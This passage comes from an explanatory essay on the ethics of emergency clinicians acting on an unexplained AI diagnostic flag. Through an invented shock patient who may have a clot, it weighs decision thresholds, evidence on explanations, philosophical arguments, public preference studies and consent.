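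An explanation matters to this decision only if it could change what the clinician does. If her true chance of a clot in the misled cases were 15% instead of 10%, it would still be above the treatment threshold. With no scan available, she should then get the drug whatever the explanation showed, and time spent on the explanation would be wasted. If the half-hour scan is available, the explanation matters only if it brings her chance below 37%. Learning that the model's estimate was too high, and that 60% would be more accurate, wouldn't affect her treatment.

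An explanation can also make the decision worse by leading the clinician to doubt a sound output. Withholding the drug from patients with an 80% chance of a clot leads to 34.6 more deaths per 100 such patients. If no scan is available, a false alarm on about 1 in 170 sound outputs would cancel the explanation's whole benefit, even if the explanation appeared instantly. If the clinician responds to doubt by ordering a scan, the benefit disappears only when false alarms reach about 1 in 14 sound outputs. So when an explanation casts doubt on the flag and a scan is available, scanning is much safer than withholding the drug.

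### Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

The calculation assumes that a clinician who sees a faithful explanation of a misled model will notice the problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some cases came with the output of a deliberately biased model, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, and those for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the disease.

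Without the model, the clinicians got 73.0% of diagnoses right. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Predictions from the sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them.

Even if the heat maps helped, they prevented only about a fifth of the harm from the biased models. If an explanation revealed the flaw in a fifth of the cases where the AI would mislead the clinician, the longest wait worth accepting for the invented patient would fall from 38 seconds to about 7.

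The trial is one of 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six (including the *JAMA* trial) and made it worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations worked as intended and lowered clinicians' trust in the AI when its advice was wrong.

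The kind of explanation and the clinician's experience may account for some of these differences. One study found that reasons specific to the patient worked better than a general description of the model and its performance, and that when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not less experienced clinicians. That fits the asthma case, where recognising the flaw required medical knowledge. A junior doctor alone at night, who has the most to gain from help, may therefore be the least able to spot a bad reason.

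Very little of this evidence comes from emergencies. Only two of the 45 studies in the review took place in real clinical care, and most used images or video. In one study that limited clinicians' time, the limit worsened their performance when they worked without AI, but relying on AI made up for the loss. That reliance would presumably do harm if the advice were wrong.

### Explanations that nobody has time to check

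*When time is of the essence* (Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler, 2025) argues that explanations may be unsuitable for some urgent decisions. Explanations can contain errors, and finding them often takes close study. A surgeon in the middle of an operation has no time for that, and might act on a mistaken explanation because it seems reasonable. Wabro's summary for a general audience, *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*, suggests that a well-designed opaque system could then be ethically preferable to a poorly designed one with explanations. Wabro and his co-authors still recommend explanations, but only where neither the scientific evidence nor the views of the people involved count against using them in that setting.

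An experiment in Vienna gives this argument partial support. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients, at about three minutes per patient. The physicians then saw a computer's estimate and could revise their own. For about half of the patients, the computer also displayed a chart of influential factors, which the researchers had filled with random values.

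Months later, the physicians who remembered the two systems rated their trust in the one with the meaningless chart at 7 out of 10, and in the other at 4. So an uninformative explanation seems to have increased trust in the system in hindsight, but it did not make the physicians follow the advice more. They moved 31% of the way towards the computer's estimate with the chart and 35% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some physicians had questioned the factors in the chart, which may have offset any gain in trust.

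Wabro and colleagues' argument is strongest against explanations that take minutes to check. Räz and colleagues think that shorter ones can still be useful. They imagine a man with a stroke who reaches hospital at 8:40 and is on his way to have the clot removed at 9:15. They suggest that a short phrase may be enough early in his care, because a longer explanation could delay treatment too much. They add that the phrase should draw only on clinically verified information. Staff can study fuller explanations while he is recovering.

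In the invented case, the system might display "estimate based mainly on low blood pressure, fast heart rate and surgery last week". The patient has not had surgery. Her husband could say so, and the clinician would realise that the system had used a wrong entry, perhaps from another patient's record. An explanation is worth a delay of up to 38 seconds here. Reading the phrase and asking him takes perhaps 15 seconds, but comparing her with similar past cases would take too long. The phrase would reveal only some flaws, and it can't show that the model has learned a misleading pattern about low blood pressure, for example. But the clinician can check it without understanding the model.

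Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive-care clinicians. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and 10 wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate. The clinicians expected to need explanations less as they gained experience with a system. They were not very concerned that two explanation methods gave different reasons, provided the alert was right, but they saw only correct alerts. A clinician who doesn't yet know whether an alert is right has more reason to worry about conflicting explanations.

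*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 British clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms. Most didn't mind whether they understood how it worked, as long as it was highly accurate. One emergency doctor said, "I actually want to know less," and several clinicians said that emergencies leave no time to reason about a computer's output.

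That preference depends on being assured that the AI is accurate, and a clinician may not have that assurance. A junior doctor in the same interviews recalled a machine labelling a patient's trace as showing the most urgent kind of heart attack. The doctor couldn't find any sign of it on the trace and was terrified. If the machine had highlighted the part of the trace that led to its label, the doctor could have looked there first.

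## Whether it is right to act without an explanation

Suppose the calculation favours giving the invented patient the clot-dissolving drug at once, and no useful explanation can arrive in time. The clinician can cite the system's track record but can't say what led it to flag a clot in this woman. Ethicists disagree about whether the track record is enough to justify treating her. Blackman and Veerapen describe two camps. One follows the philosopher Alex John London, who judges medical AI mainly by its results. The other follows Luciano Floridi, whose framework made explicability a principle of AI ethics.

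### The argument from results

The case for acting has four premises:

1. Clinicians owe patients the treatment with the best expected outcome.
2. A validated system can help identify that treatment, even if nobody can follow how it works.
3. Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands.
4. A reliable method can justify a belief without giving any insight into how the method works.

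If all four are true, the clinician may give the drug, and perhaps must. London thinks refusing accurate systems because they are opaque leads to deaths. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes him as calling it "simply a lethal prejudice" to have a blanket preference for simpler models without evidence of benefits that make up for their errors.

The first premise fits the invented case fairly well. Of 100 flagged patients with an 80% chance of a clot, about 10 die from the delay if the clinician scans first. Giving the drug at once kills between 1 and 2 of the 20 who have no clot. Some people think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient with a drug than to let one die waiting. To prefer the scan for that reason, they would have to count each death from the drug as nearly seven times as bad as a death from the delay. If the chance of a clot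 is 30%, they can prefer the scan without weighting the deaths differently, because the drug would kill more patients than the delay.

However, these figures measure only survival. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, points out that decisions about a patient's care also depend on the patient's values, so an AI output alone cannot determine them. Someone who feared disability from a brain haemorrhage more than death might reasonably prefer the scan. The first premise is therefore plausible only if "best" means best by the patient's values.

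The second premise holds for the invented patient only if the hospital has checked how often the flags are right among its own patients in shock. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen argue that a drug's effect in trials usually carries over to ordinary hospitals, whereas an AI model may do much worse in another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen reply that explanations don't solve this problem, because a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation. Their reply seems right, but it makes local testing more important.

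London also responds to the example of the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. He says that with fuller information about treatment, even a simple system would learn how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. A flag for embolism is less prone to this mistake because a scan can show whether there was a clot. The hospital's figures could still mislead if doctors scanned only the patients they already suspected of having a clot.

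### Treatments that nobody can explain

The third premise is true of many treatments. Hatherley and colleagues cite London's examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, whose effect on mood remains uncertain. Explanations can also be wrong. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

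But these examples are a poor match for the invented case. Doctors know how the clot-dissolving drug works, but not whether this patient has a clot. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium may not be able to explain how it affects the brain, but can give a reason for prescribing it to a particular patient, such as her bipolar disorder. An unexplained diagnosis leaves the clinician short of reasons for treating the particular patient.

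Blackman and Veerapen offer closer comparisons. Doctors diagnose some diseases only by ruling out the alternatives, and about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. Blackman and Veerapen reject the popular comparison with magnetic resonance imaging because the radiologists who interpret those scans understand the physics.

An experienced doctor's hunch may be the best comparison. Suppose a senior colleague glances at the patient and says "that's a clot" but can't say why. The clinician could still ask whether the colleague had considered bleeding or knew about a recent fall. People often misreport their own reasoning, but whether the colleague knew about the fall can be checked. So the fact that doctors accept hunches doesn't show that a clinician should accept an AI's flag without being able to ask even whether the AI had that kind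 of information.

### Belief based on a track record

The philosophers Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defended the fourth premise in 2021. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, people can be justified in believing a system's results because the system is reliable, even if they can't see how it works. If four in five flags on patients in shock are right, the clinician can reasonably believe that a flagged patient in shock has an 80% chance of a clot. Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action, and that doctors still have to deliberate about what to do.

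The track record becomes harder to apply once the clinician learns something unusual about the patient. Suppose her husband says she has had a high fever for days, which suggests an infection. Suppose also that such a fever is eight times as common among flagged patients without a clot as among those with one. If the fever wasn't among the system's inputs, her chance of a clot falls from 80% to 33%. If it was, and the 80% is accurate for feverish patients too, her chance is still 80%.

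Treating at once is better than doing the half-hour scan first only if the chance of a clot is above 37%. The clinician should therefore scan if the system didn't know about the fever and give the drug if it did. If she doesn't know whether the system had this information, she can't tell whether this patient is an exception to its record.

The strongest reason to object to an unexplained diagnosis is that the clinician can't tell whether the system considered the patient's fever, but a full explanation isn't needed to deal with this. The clinician needs to know whether the system uses temperature and whether it had a reading for this patient. The hospital can publish a list of the system's inputs in advance, and the display can show which ones were missing. Knowing the inputs doesn't reveal how the system weighs them, so the hospital would also have to check the system's accuracy among feverish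 patients.

### Hinton's surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who pioneered neural networks, made a well-known version of the accuracy-first argument in 2020. In his hypothetical, a cancer patient can choose an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works, or a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Many people would choose the AI surgeon in Hinton's example, but the example leaves out the option of waiting. To match the emergency, it would need a third choice, such as testing whether the patient has cancer at all while any cancer keeps growing. She would need to know how quickly the cancer would grow and how much harm unnecessary surgery would do, as well as the surgeons' cure rates, to decide whether to have the test.

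Hinton's percentages also measure outcomes, whereas the invented system's 80% is the share of its flags that are right. The figures comparable to Hinton's are survival rates. If the chance of a clot is 80%, about 82% of patients survive with immediate treatment and 73% survive if the clinician scans first, a gap almost as large as the one between Hinton's surgeons. If the chance is 30%, slightly more survive with the scan. A clinician who cares only about results should therefore sometimes scan first, even though the system is equally opaque in both cases.

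Hinton asked about the law, and the patient in his example could choose for herself. Someone could oppose banning the AI surgeon and still think a doctor needs a better justification to choose it for a patient who is too ill to be asked.

### When the clinician disagrees with the system

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that clinicians do their work better when they can examine a system's reasons. They define *critical engagement* as looking at why a model made a recommendation, considering how those reasons bear on one's own judgement, and then deciding whether to change one's mind. In one of their examples, a doctor finds that a model recommended a different treatment partly because of the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked.

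That doctor would face a dilemma if the model were opaque. If the model is more accurate than she is, following her own judgement gives the patient a worse expected outcome. If she defers to the model, she abandons her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, which Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu see as a threat to her integrity. She might also invent a reason for the model's recommendation and so deceive herself and the patient.

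The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel suggest asking another doctor to settle such disagreements. But they say that if nobody can examine the system's reasons, the disagreement is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". In the invented case, a second doctor could re-examine the patient and might notice something new, but would know no more about the flag than the first.

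London would probably side with the system more often. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he says that professionals overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better. That is a good reason for clinicians to be humble, but the system's overall accuracy doesn't show how accurate it is in the cases where clinicians disagree with it.

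The hospital can separately measure how often the system is right when the clinician disagrees with it. Suppose clinicians who haven't yet seen the flag suspect a clot in 75 of 100 flagged patients, and 72 of those 75 have one. Of the other 25, only 8 have a clot. The system is then right about 80% of all flagged patients, but only 32% of those whose clinician disagrees. That is below the 37% threshold, so a clinician who disagrees should scan first. If the hospital instead found that 15 of the 25 (60%) had a clot, the clinician should treat at once.

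With these figures, a doctor could respond sensibly to a disagreement with the system without knowing its reasons. The figures also weaken the objection about integrity. If she learns that the system is usually right in such cases, she has a reason to change her estimate, just as a surprising blood test would give her one. She still wouldn't find out what she had missed, but that is a smaller loss than the patient's death.

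### What the clinician can tell the patient

Holm contrasts two views of when a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output. The *Explanation View* requires access to a post-hoc explanation of why the system produced that output. The *Validation View* requires only that the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to medical drugs and devices.

Holm defends the Explanation View by appealing to shared decision-making, in which the doctor and patient discuss the evidence and the patient's wishes. In his example, a doctor consults an opaque system about a woman with breast cancer, and it recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why this operation is likely to work better for her than the alternatives. She therefore lacks information she needs for a decision that will affect the rest of her life.

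The invented patient is confused and in shock, so she can't take part in a discussion like that. Holm limits his claim to decisions that should be shared, and accepts that validation alone may sometimes justify deferring to a system. His argument therefore requires an explanation for the woman with breast cancer, who has time to ask questions and think about the answers, but not for the invented patient before she gets the drug.

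If the invented patient recovers, she may want to know why she received a dangerous drug before a scan. The clinician could tell her that a system had flagged a clot, that four in five such flags at this hospital were right, that waiting would probably have been more dangerous, and that the team had found no sign of bleeding. This explains the decision but not why the system flagged a clot. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu think "the accurate AI model said I should" is an incomplete explanation, but they accept that it may sometimes be adequate. The clinician's answer is better than that explanation because the patient can question each part of it.

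It would be wrong to give a patient a medical explanation that played no part in the decision. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu warn about language models built to justify another system's recommendations, comparing these models to a skilled speaker who can defend any conclusion. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions. Clinicians can use such explanations honestly if they tell the patient that they are approximate.

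### Whether interpretable systems help more patients

Hatherley and colleagues challenge London using his own criterion, the effect on patients. They argue that an accurate output doesn't help patients if clinicians ignore it, and they cite research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people keep rejecting a system's advice even though following it would produce better results. This happens more often when users are experts, have seen the system make a mistake, or find it opaque.

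Invented figures can show how large this effect would have to be. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive in shock and 300 have a clot. An opaque system flags 270 of the 300, an interpretable one flags 240, and each also flags 70 patients without a clot. Clinicians give the drug at once to patients whose flags they accept and scan everyone else first.

If clinicians follow every flag, the opaque system saves 27.5 more lives than scanning everyone, and the interpretable system saves 23.9 more. The interpretable system, though less accurate, saves more lives than the opaque one if clinicians follow all of its flags but fewer than about 87% of the opaque system's. This assumes that clinicians ignore correct and incorrect flags equally often. If they could tell which flags were wrong, ignoring those would help.

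A hospital might respond by training its staff to follow the opaque system. That could save more lives than buying a less accurate one, but it could also teach staff to follow the system when it is wrong. Hatherley and colleagues argue that nobody can assume in advance that the more accurate system will be better for patients, so the hospital needs to measure how patients fare when clinicians use each one, rather than reject the opaque system outright.

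They also note that some clinicians care less about accuracy when the system only has to draw attention to something. One pathologist in a study they cite was content with software that pointed out suspicious areas without being very accurate, because the pathologist would examine them anyway. A flag that only prompts the clinician to call the CT team therefore doesn't need to be as accurate as one that prompts her to give the drug.

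Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu add that explanations can teach clinicians, a benefit that wouldn't show up in comparisons of short-term survival. They imagine a nurse who senses that a patient is in cardiac arrest but can't say why. An AI system confirms it and points to the patient's breathing pattern, so the nurse knows what to look for next time. Over the years, such lessons might help many patients. But a clinician can learn them by studying the explanation after the emergency, when reading it no longer delays treatment.

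### Whether explicability is a principle of its own

If explicability had moral weight of its own, acting without an explanation might be wrong even when it gave the patient the best chance of survival. Ursin and colleagues argue that explicability doesn't need to be a separate principle. They examined seven position papers on AI from radiology organisations and found that almost all the reasons given for explicability fall under the four older principles of medical ethics. Explanations help doctors avoid harm and do good. They also support patients' autonomy by helping them make informed choices, and justice by helping them challenge unfair decisions.

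They also worry that adding principles weakens each one and makes conflicts harder to resolve. Public health ethics already has a list of seven, and one proposal for AI in nuclear medicine has 16.

Defenders of a fifth principle reply that it doesn't have to be as fundamental as the other four. Explicability can be an *enabling principle*, which makes it possible to meet the others. Nobody can check whether a system treats patients fairly if nobody knows how it works or who is responsible for it. Bioethicists have proposed principles of this kind before. Under Joseph DeMarco's *mutuality principle*, for example, people should prevent conflicts between the other principles where they can, instead of merely choosing which principle to follow.

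Critics also say the principle sets a double standard, because doctors can't fully explain their own decisions either. Its defenders answer that people can often explain a doctor's decision from medical training and professional norms, even when the doctor can't, whereas an AI system didn't learn its reasoning that way. This reply works better for routine decisions than for hunches. A doctor's training may explain why she looks for clots, but it may not explain what made her suspect one in a particular patient.

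For the invented patient, both sides should reach the same conclusion. If explicability matters only because it serves the other principles, it gives the clinician no reason to wait when waiting would serve those principles worse. If it is a separate principle that enables the others, the conclusion is the same, because its purpose is to help doctors benefit patients and avoid harming them. The disagreement matters more for hospitals and manufacturers, because a separate principle would make it harder for them to neglect intelligibility and accountability when no particular patient's treatment seems to depend on either.

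Some French radiologists have taken a much stricter position. According to Ursin and colleagues, they argued in a position paper that a doctor must not use an algorithm, even as a second opinion, if the doctor can't explain its result to the patient. In the invented case, this rule would stop the clinician from using the flag to call the CT team sooner, although calling sooner would carry little risk.

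### Urgency and high stakes

Urgency might justify looser standards for acting, while high stakes might require stricter ones. The emergency review by Lim and colleagues doesn't work out which should prevail when a case involves both. Part of the answer comes from the probability of a clot above which treating at once is better than waiting for a perfect test. This threshold is *H* / (*H* + *kt*), where *H* is the drug's harm to a patient without a clot and *kt* is the harm of the wait to a patient with one.

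When a disease kills faster, *k* is higher, which lowers the threshold of certainty the clinician needs before acting. If the clot did its harm half as quickly, the threshold for the half-hour scan would be 54% instead of 37%.

High stakes have no such consistent effect. They call for more caution about the drug only if the danger comes mainly from the drug, and are a reason to act sooner if it comes mainly from the disease. If both the drug and the delay became twice as deadly, *H* and *kt* would both double and the threshold would stay at 37%.

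But high stakes do make it more important for the 80% figure to be right, because more people die if it is wrong. The hospital can check the figure in the months before it starts using the system, while the clinician has only minutes. High stakes therefore justify a stricter standard for adopting a system, and a hospital can meet that standard while still requiring less explanation of the system's output at the bedside when time is short.

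If the hospital hasn't tested the system, the clinician has no good reason to believe the 80% figure and should use the flag only as a prompt to examine and scan the patient quickly. The main exception is a patient who can't have any test. The drug is then worth giving if the chance of a clot is above 13.5%, and the clinician's own findings might justify an estimate that high.

Lim and colleagues think some gains in performance would probably be worth a loss of transparency. They also suggest that what counts as an adequate explanation may differ in an emergency, where clinicians may want only information that affects what they do next. If a model used hair colour as a rough stand-in for something else, for example, that could interest a researcher but would only distract someone treating a patient in shock.

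Pressure and uncertainty can also reduce a person's blame for a mistake. Lim and colleagues add that it may be unfair to judge paramedics by the standards for hospital doctors, because their training and goals are different. A hospital that took months to choose its system can't use time pressure as an excuse. Only 13 of the 33 papers in the review discussed moral accountability, although it is divided unusually in emergencies.

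### Explaining before and afterwards

Some explanations are therefore better given before the emergency or after it.

| When | Who explains | What they can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patient arrives | The hospital and the manufacturer | What information the system uses, how accurate it is for patients in shock, and who is responsible for it |
| During the emergency | The clinician | What the team suspects, what it has ruled out, and why it can't wait |
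| Afterwards | The clinician | What part the flag played in the decision, and whether later tests confirmed it |

Blackman and Veerapen think that openness about how developers built and tested a system does more to justify relying on it than explanations of individual outputs. Much of that information is available before any patient arrives, but it can't show that someone has entered another patient's surgery in this woman's record. The clinician should therefore still make any checks that take only seconds.

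An explanation given afterwards can't protect the patient from a mistake, but Ursin and colleagues note that patients may want to understand their condition and how doctors assessed it even if no treatment depends on the answer. An explanation the next day may serve that purpose better than one during the emergency, because the patient is more likely to understand it.

Hospitals could abuse this arrangement by promising explanations later and never giving them. A duty to explain afterwards is worth little unless a named person has to carry it out and the patient knows she can ask for the explanation.

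### Trust and warranted reliance

People often say that doctors need explanations to trust AI. Lim and colleagues found that 19 of the 33 papers discussed trust, but few defined it. Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires a relationship between people or only an expectation that something will work. Holm distinguishes *genuine trust*, which involves expecting someone to have the right motives, from confidence that something is reliable. A patient can genuinely trust a doctor, but on Holm's view nobody can trust an opaque AI system that way, because it can't have the right motives.

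The more useful question for a clinician is whether relying on the system is *warranted*. Relying on a system means acting on the expectation that it is right often enough for the purpose, which is warranted if there is good evidence for that expectation. Someone can trust a system without such evidence, like the Vienna physicians who recalled having more trust in the system with the meaningless chart. A clinician can also feel uneasy about using a system despite good evidence that it is accurate.

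Whether an unexplained diagnosis justifies acting also depends on the action. A system whose flags are right 30% of the time is reliable enough to justify calling the CT team, but not giving the drug before the half-hour scan.

Lim and colleagues suggest that trust may not be a useful idea in emergencies, where patients have no time to develop it and may depend on people and machines because they have no choice. They propose concentrating on making emergency systems safe, reliable and fair. The invented patient may never have met the doctor or heard of the system, and she can't judge either. Her trust in them has little effect on whether the drug is right for her. She needs the hospital to have tested the system on patients like her, and the doctor to know the results.

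## What patients would choose and what they can consent to

The invented patient is too confused to say whether she would want the drug before a scan. Researchers have put similar choices to people who were not in an emergency, and their answers seem to conflict. When British jurors had to choose between accuracy and explanation for medical decisions, nearly all chose accuracy, but in several surveys people cared more about explanations.

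### The citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people, chosen to resemble the population, who hear expert evidence before answering a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two five-day juries of 18 people each, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. One expert argued for accuracy and another for explanations, and the jurors then voted on which of three AI systems to use in each of four scenarios.

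The least accurate system followed rules that human experts had written, so it could explain its decisions fully. The middle one was about as accurate as a human expert and could show which information mattered, but not how it mattered. The most accurate was a deep neural network that gave no explanation.

| Scenario | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
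|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offering offenders rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the stroke scenario, jurors learned that a fast and accurate diagnosis greatly improves a patient's chances, but that hospitals don't always have a specialist available. A system that fully explained its diagnoses would have misdiagnosed 25 of every 100 patients, compared with 5 for a system that gave no explanation. Ten jurors said an explanation was fairly or very important for a stroke patient, but at least five of them voted for the system that gave none.

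*Project explAIn* (2019), a report by the ICO, the British data protection regulator that helped commission the juries, describes the jurors' reasons. They wanted doctors to fix the problem first and thought explanations could come later. Some added that an explanation would be little use because patients can't change the facts behind a diagnosis. A few jurors disagreed. One feared that if a machine was nearly always right, doctors would follow it even when it was wrong. Another wanted to know who would be responsible for a fatal mistake.

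In the criminal justice scenario, a system would decide which people charged with minor offences could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of going to court. Twenty-eight of the 36 jurors wanted at least a partial explanation. An offender could use it to challenge the decision or change their behaviour, and it might reveal bias. The jurors seem to have judged explanations by how useful they would be to the person receiving them. They gave less thought to how a doctor could use one, for example to notice that the system had used another patient's record.

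Urgency probably wasn't the main reason jurors preferred accuracy. HeRC's project summary *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI* reports that jurors considered speed essential for stroke but not for kidney matching, yet the kidney vote favored accuracy even more strongly.

The juries also faced a different choice from the one in the invented case. The stroke system analysed brain scans along with symptoms and medical history, so nobody had to decide whether to treat before scanning. The evidence jurors heard may also have favoured accuracy. For the medical scenarios, they heard from a stroke charity worker and a patient waiting for a kidney, but for the other scenarios they heard from professionals who would use the system, not from people it would assess.

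### Surveys that vary several features

In a *conjoint survey*, people choose repeatedly between imaginary options that differ in several ways, and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature mattered. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,027 Danish adults this way for *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) adapted the survey for *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, which covered 596 people in Singapore.

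| Feature | Options | Weight in Denmark | Weight in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Doctor or AI system | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Explanation | As good as a doctor's, worse, or none | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Fairness | Tested for discrimination or not | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| Performance | As good as a doctor, somewhat better, or much better | 6.6% | About 9% |
| Task | Diagnosis or treatment | 3.0% | About 5% |
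| Severity | Minor illness only, or severe illness too | 1.5% | About 11% |

Every system people could choose was at least as good as a doctor, and Ploug and colleagues accept that including worse ones would probably have changed the result. The low weight for performance therefore doesn't mean that people care little about wrong diagnoses.

The Danish survey also gives each option a score, and the totals show how people would have chosen between particular systems. The average respondent would give up some accuracy for an explanation, since an unexplained system that performs much better than a doctor scores −0.57 for performance and explanation combined, while a fully explained one that only equals a doctor scores 0.79. But an unexplained system with a doctor responsible for the decision scores 1.06, while a fully explained one that is itself responsible scores −0.79. If they had to choose,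 these respondents would rather have a responsible doctor than an explanation, and the invented patient has a responsible doctor.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI system diagnosed a rash from a photograph. Each person compared six pairs of visits, which differed in how well the AI performed and in other features, but not in whether it explained its diagnosis. Performance mattered most. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. Having a clinician present added 18.4 points, about as much as improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to equally good (19.1 points).

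Hekler and Buettner (2026) report in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that surveyed dermatology patients gave more weight to explainability (26.6%) than to diagnostic accuracy (20.6%). The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before (29.5% to 16.0%). About 42% of patients said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decision.

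### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what people had to give up to get an explanation. Jurors who wanted a full explanation had to accept a system less accurate than a human expert, whereas the Danes could have one from a system as good as a doctor. Toh and colleagues describe an American study in which participants said that understanding an AI system mattered more when the stakes were high, but chose accuracy when they had to trade one against the other.

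A forced choice doesn't always have that effect. Toh and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 13,800 hospital patients in 43 countries, in which about 70% preferred explainable AI even if it was somewhat less accurate. An unspecified loss of accuracy is easier to accept than 20 extra wrong diagnoses per 100 patients, and the jurors had five days to think about their choice. Hekler and Buettner describe another survey that did give figures, in which about 58% of people were uncomfortable with an unexplainable system that was more than 98% accurate, and 77% with one that was 90% accurate. Even people who dislike unexplainable systems seem to dislike them less when they are more accurate.

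The surveys also provide little evidence about the effect of urgency. A rash is usually not urgent, and the Danish respondents imagined a diagnosis or treatment in hospital without being told that delay could kill them. Urgency may make people more willing to go without an explanation, but none of these studies varied urgency alone.

### How far preferences can guide a clinician

When nobody knows what a patient wants, the clinician has to guess, and most people's preferences are a better guide than the clinician's own. Clinicians' preferences may be quite different from the public's. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, though it didn't ask them to give up any accuracy in exchange. Preference studies can also help hospitals write their rules. People in Denmark, Singapore and the United States all valued a doctor's involvement,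 which is a good reason to keep a named doctor in charge of the decision even if the system becomes more accurate than the doctor.

A vote cannot establish, however, that four in five flags are right or that the drug is safe enough. People may also value the wrong evidence. The American respondents gave less weight to certification by a local hospital (7.8 points) than to approval by the national regulator or certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital group (11.1 points each). Yet local testing exposed the Epic sepsis model's failures at Michigan.

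A majority of jurors can't consent for an individual patient. Five jurors wanted a partial explanation for stroke patients even though it meant more wrong diagnoses, and the hypothetical patient might have agreed with them.

A more useful study would describe her case and ask people to choose between having the drug now, with 82 of 100 such patients surviving, and having the scan first, with 73 surviving. Researchers could then narrow the gap in survival until people changed their choice. The answers would show how much risk people would accept for a confirmed diagnosis, which is closer to the clinician's problem than a choice between two systems.

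### Treatment without consent

Most legal systems let doctors treat a patient without consent if she can't decide for herself, can't safely wait until she is able to, and hasn't validly refused the treatment in advance. This *emergency exception* covers only what she needs in the meantime. For the invented patient, that means the heparin, the scan, and the clot-dissolving drug if waiting would be more dangerous than giving it.

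The exception lets the clinician treat her without her consent, but it doesn't make up for missing evidence. If her chance of a clot is 30%, the clinician should still scan her before treating.

She may still be able to decide even if she is confused. She needs to understand the choice, remember it long enough to weigh it, and communicate an answer. The clinician can tell her in two sentences that she may have a clot and that the drug could cause serious bleeding, then check whether she understands. If she understands and says no, the exception no longer applies.

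An earlier refusal can matter even if it doesn't mention the drug. Suppose the patient carries a card refusing blood transfusions. Doctors would find it harder to save her if she bled, so among patients like her who have no clot, the drug might kill 12 in 100 instead of 7. Treating before the half-hour scan would then be justified only if the chance of a clot were at least 50%, up from 37%. At 80%, the clinician should still give the drug, but has to respect the card if she bleeds.

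### Whether to mention the system

Patients consent to treatments, and doctors don't normally ask for separate consent to use a risk score or a laboratory machine. One view is that an AI flag likewise needs no special mention. The opposing view is that many people would want to know about it, as the dermatology survey suggests, and that someone might reasonably refuse a dangerous drug if the main reason for giving it was an AI flag that nobody could explain.

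The best test of whether to tell the patient about the AI's flag seems to be how much the decision depends on it. If a scan has already shown the clot, the flag no longer matters to her choice, and the doctor can leave it out. If the flag is the main reason for treating her without scanning first, leaving it out would mislead her about why the doctor is confident. One sentence is enough to explain the flag: "A computer system that is right about four times in five here suggests a clot, but we don't know why." She also needs to hear that nobody has confirmed the diagnosis and that she could wait for a scan.

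A poster or an admission leaflet can't replace that sentence, because a woman who arrives in shock won't have read it. She can't take part in the discussion, so the clinician should briefly tell her husband, if he is there, and tell her when she recovers.

### What relatives are owed

Whether her husband can decide for her depends on where they live. In England, he can't consent or refuse on her behalf unless she or a court has given him that authority, but doctors have to ask him about her wishes if practicable. In many American states, a spouse can decide for a patient who can't, if doctors can reach the spouse in time.

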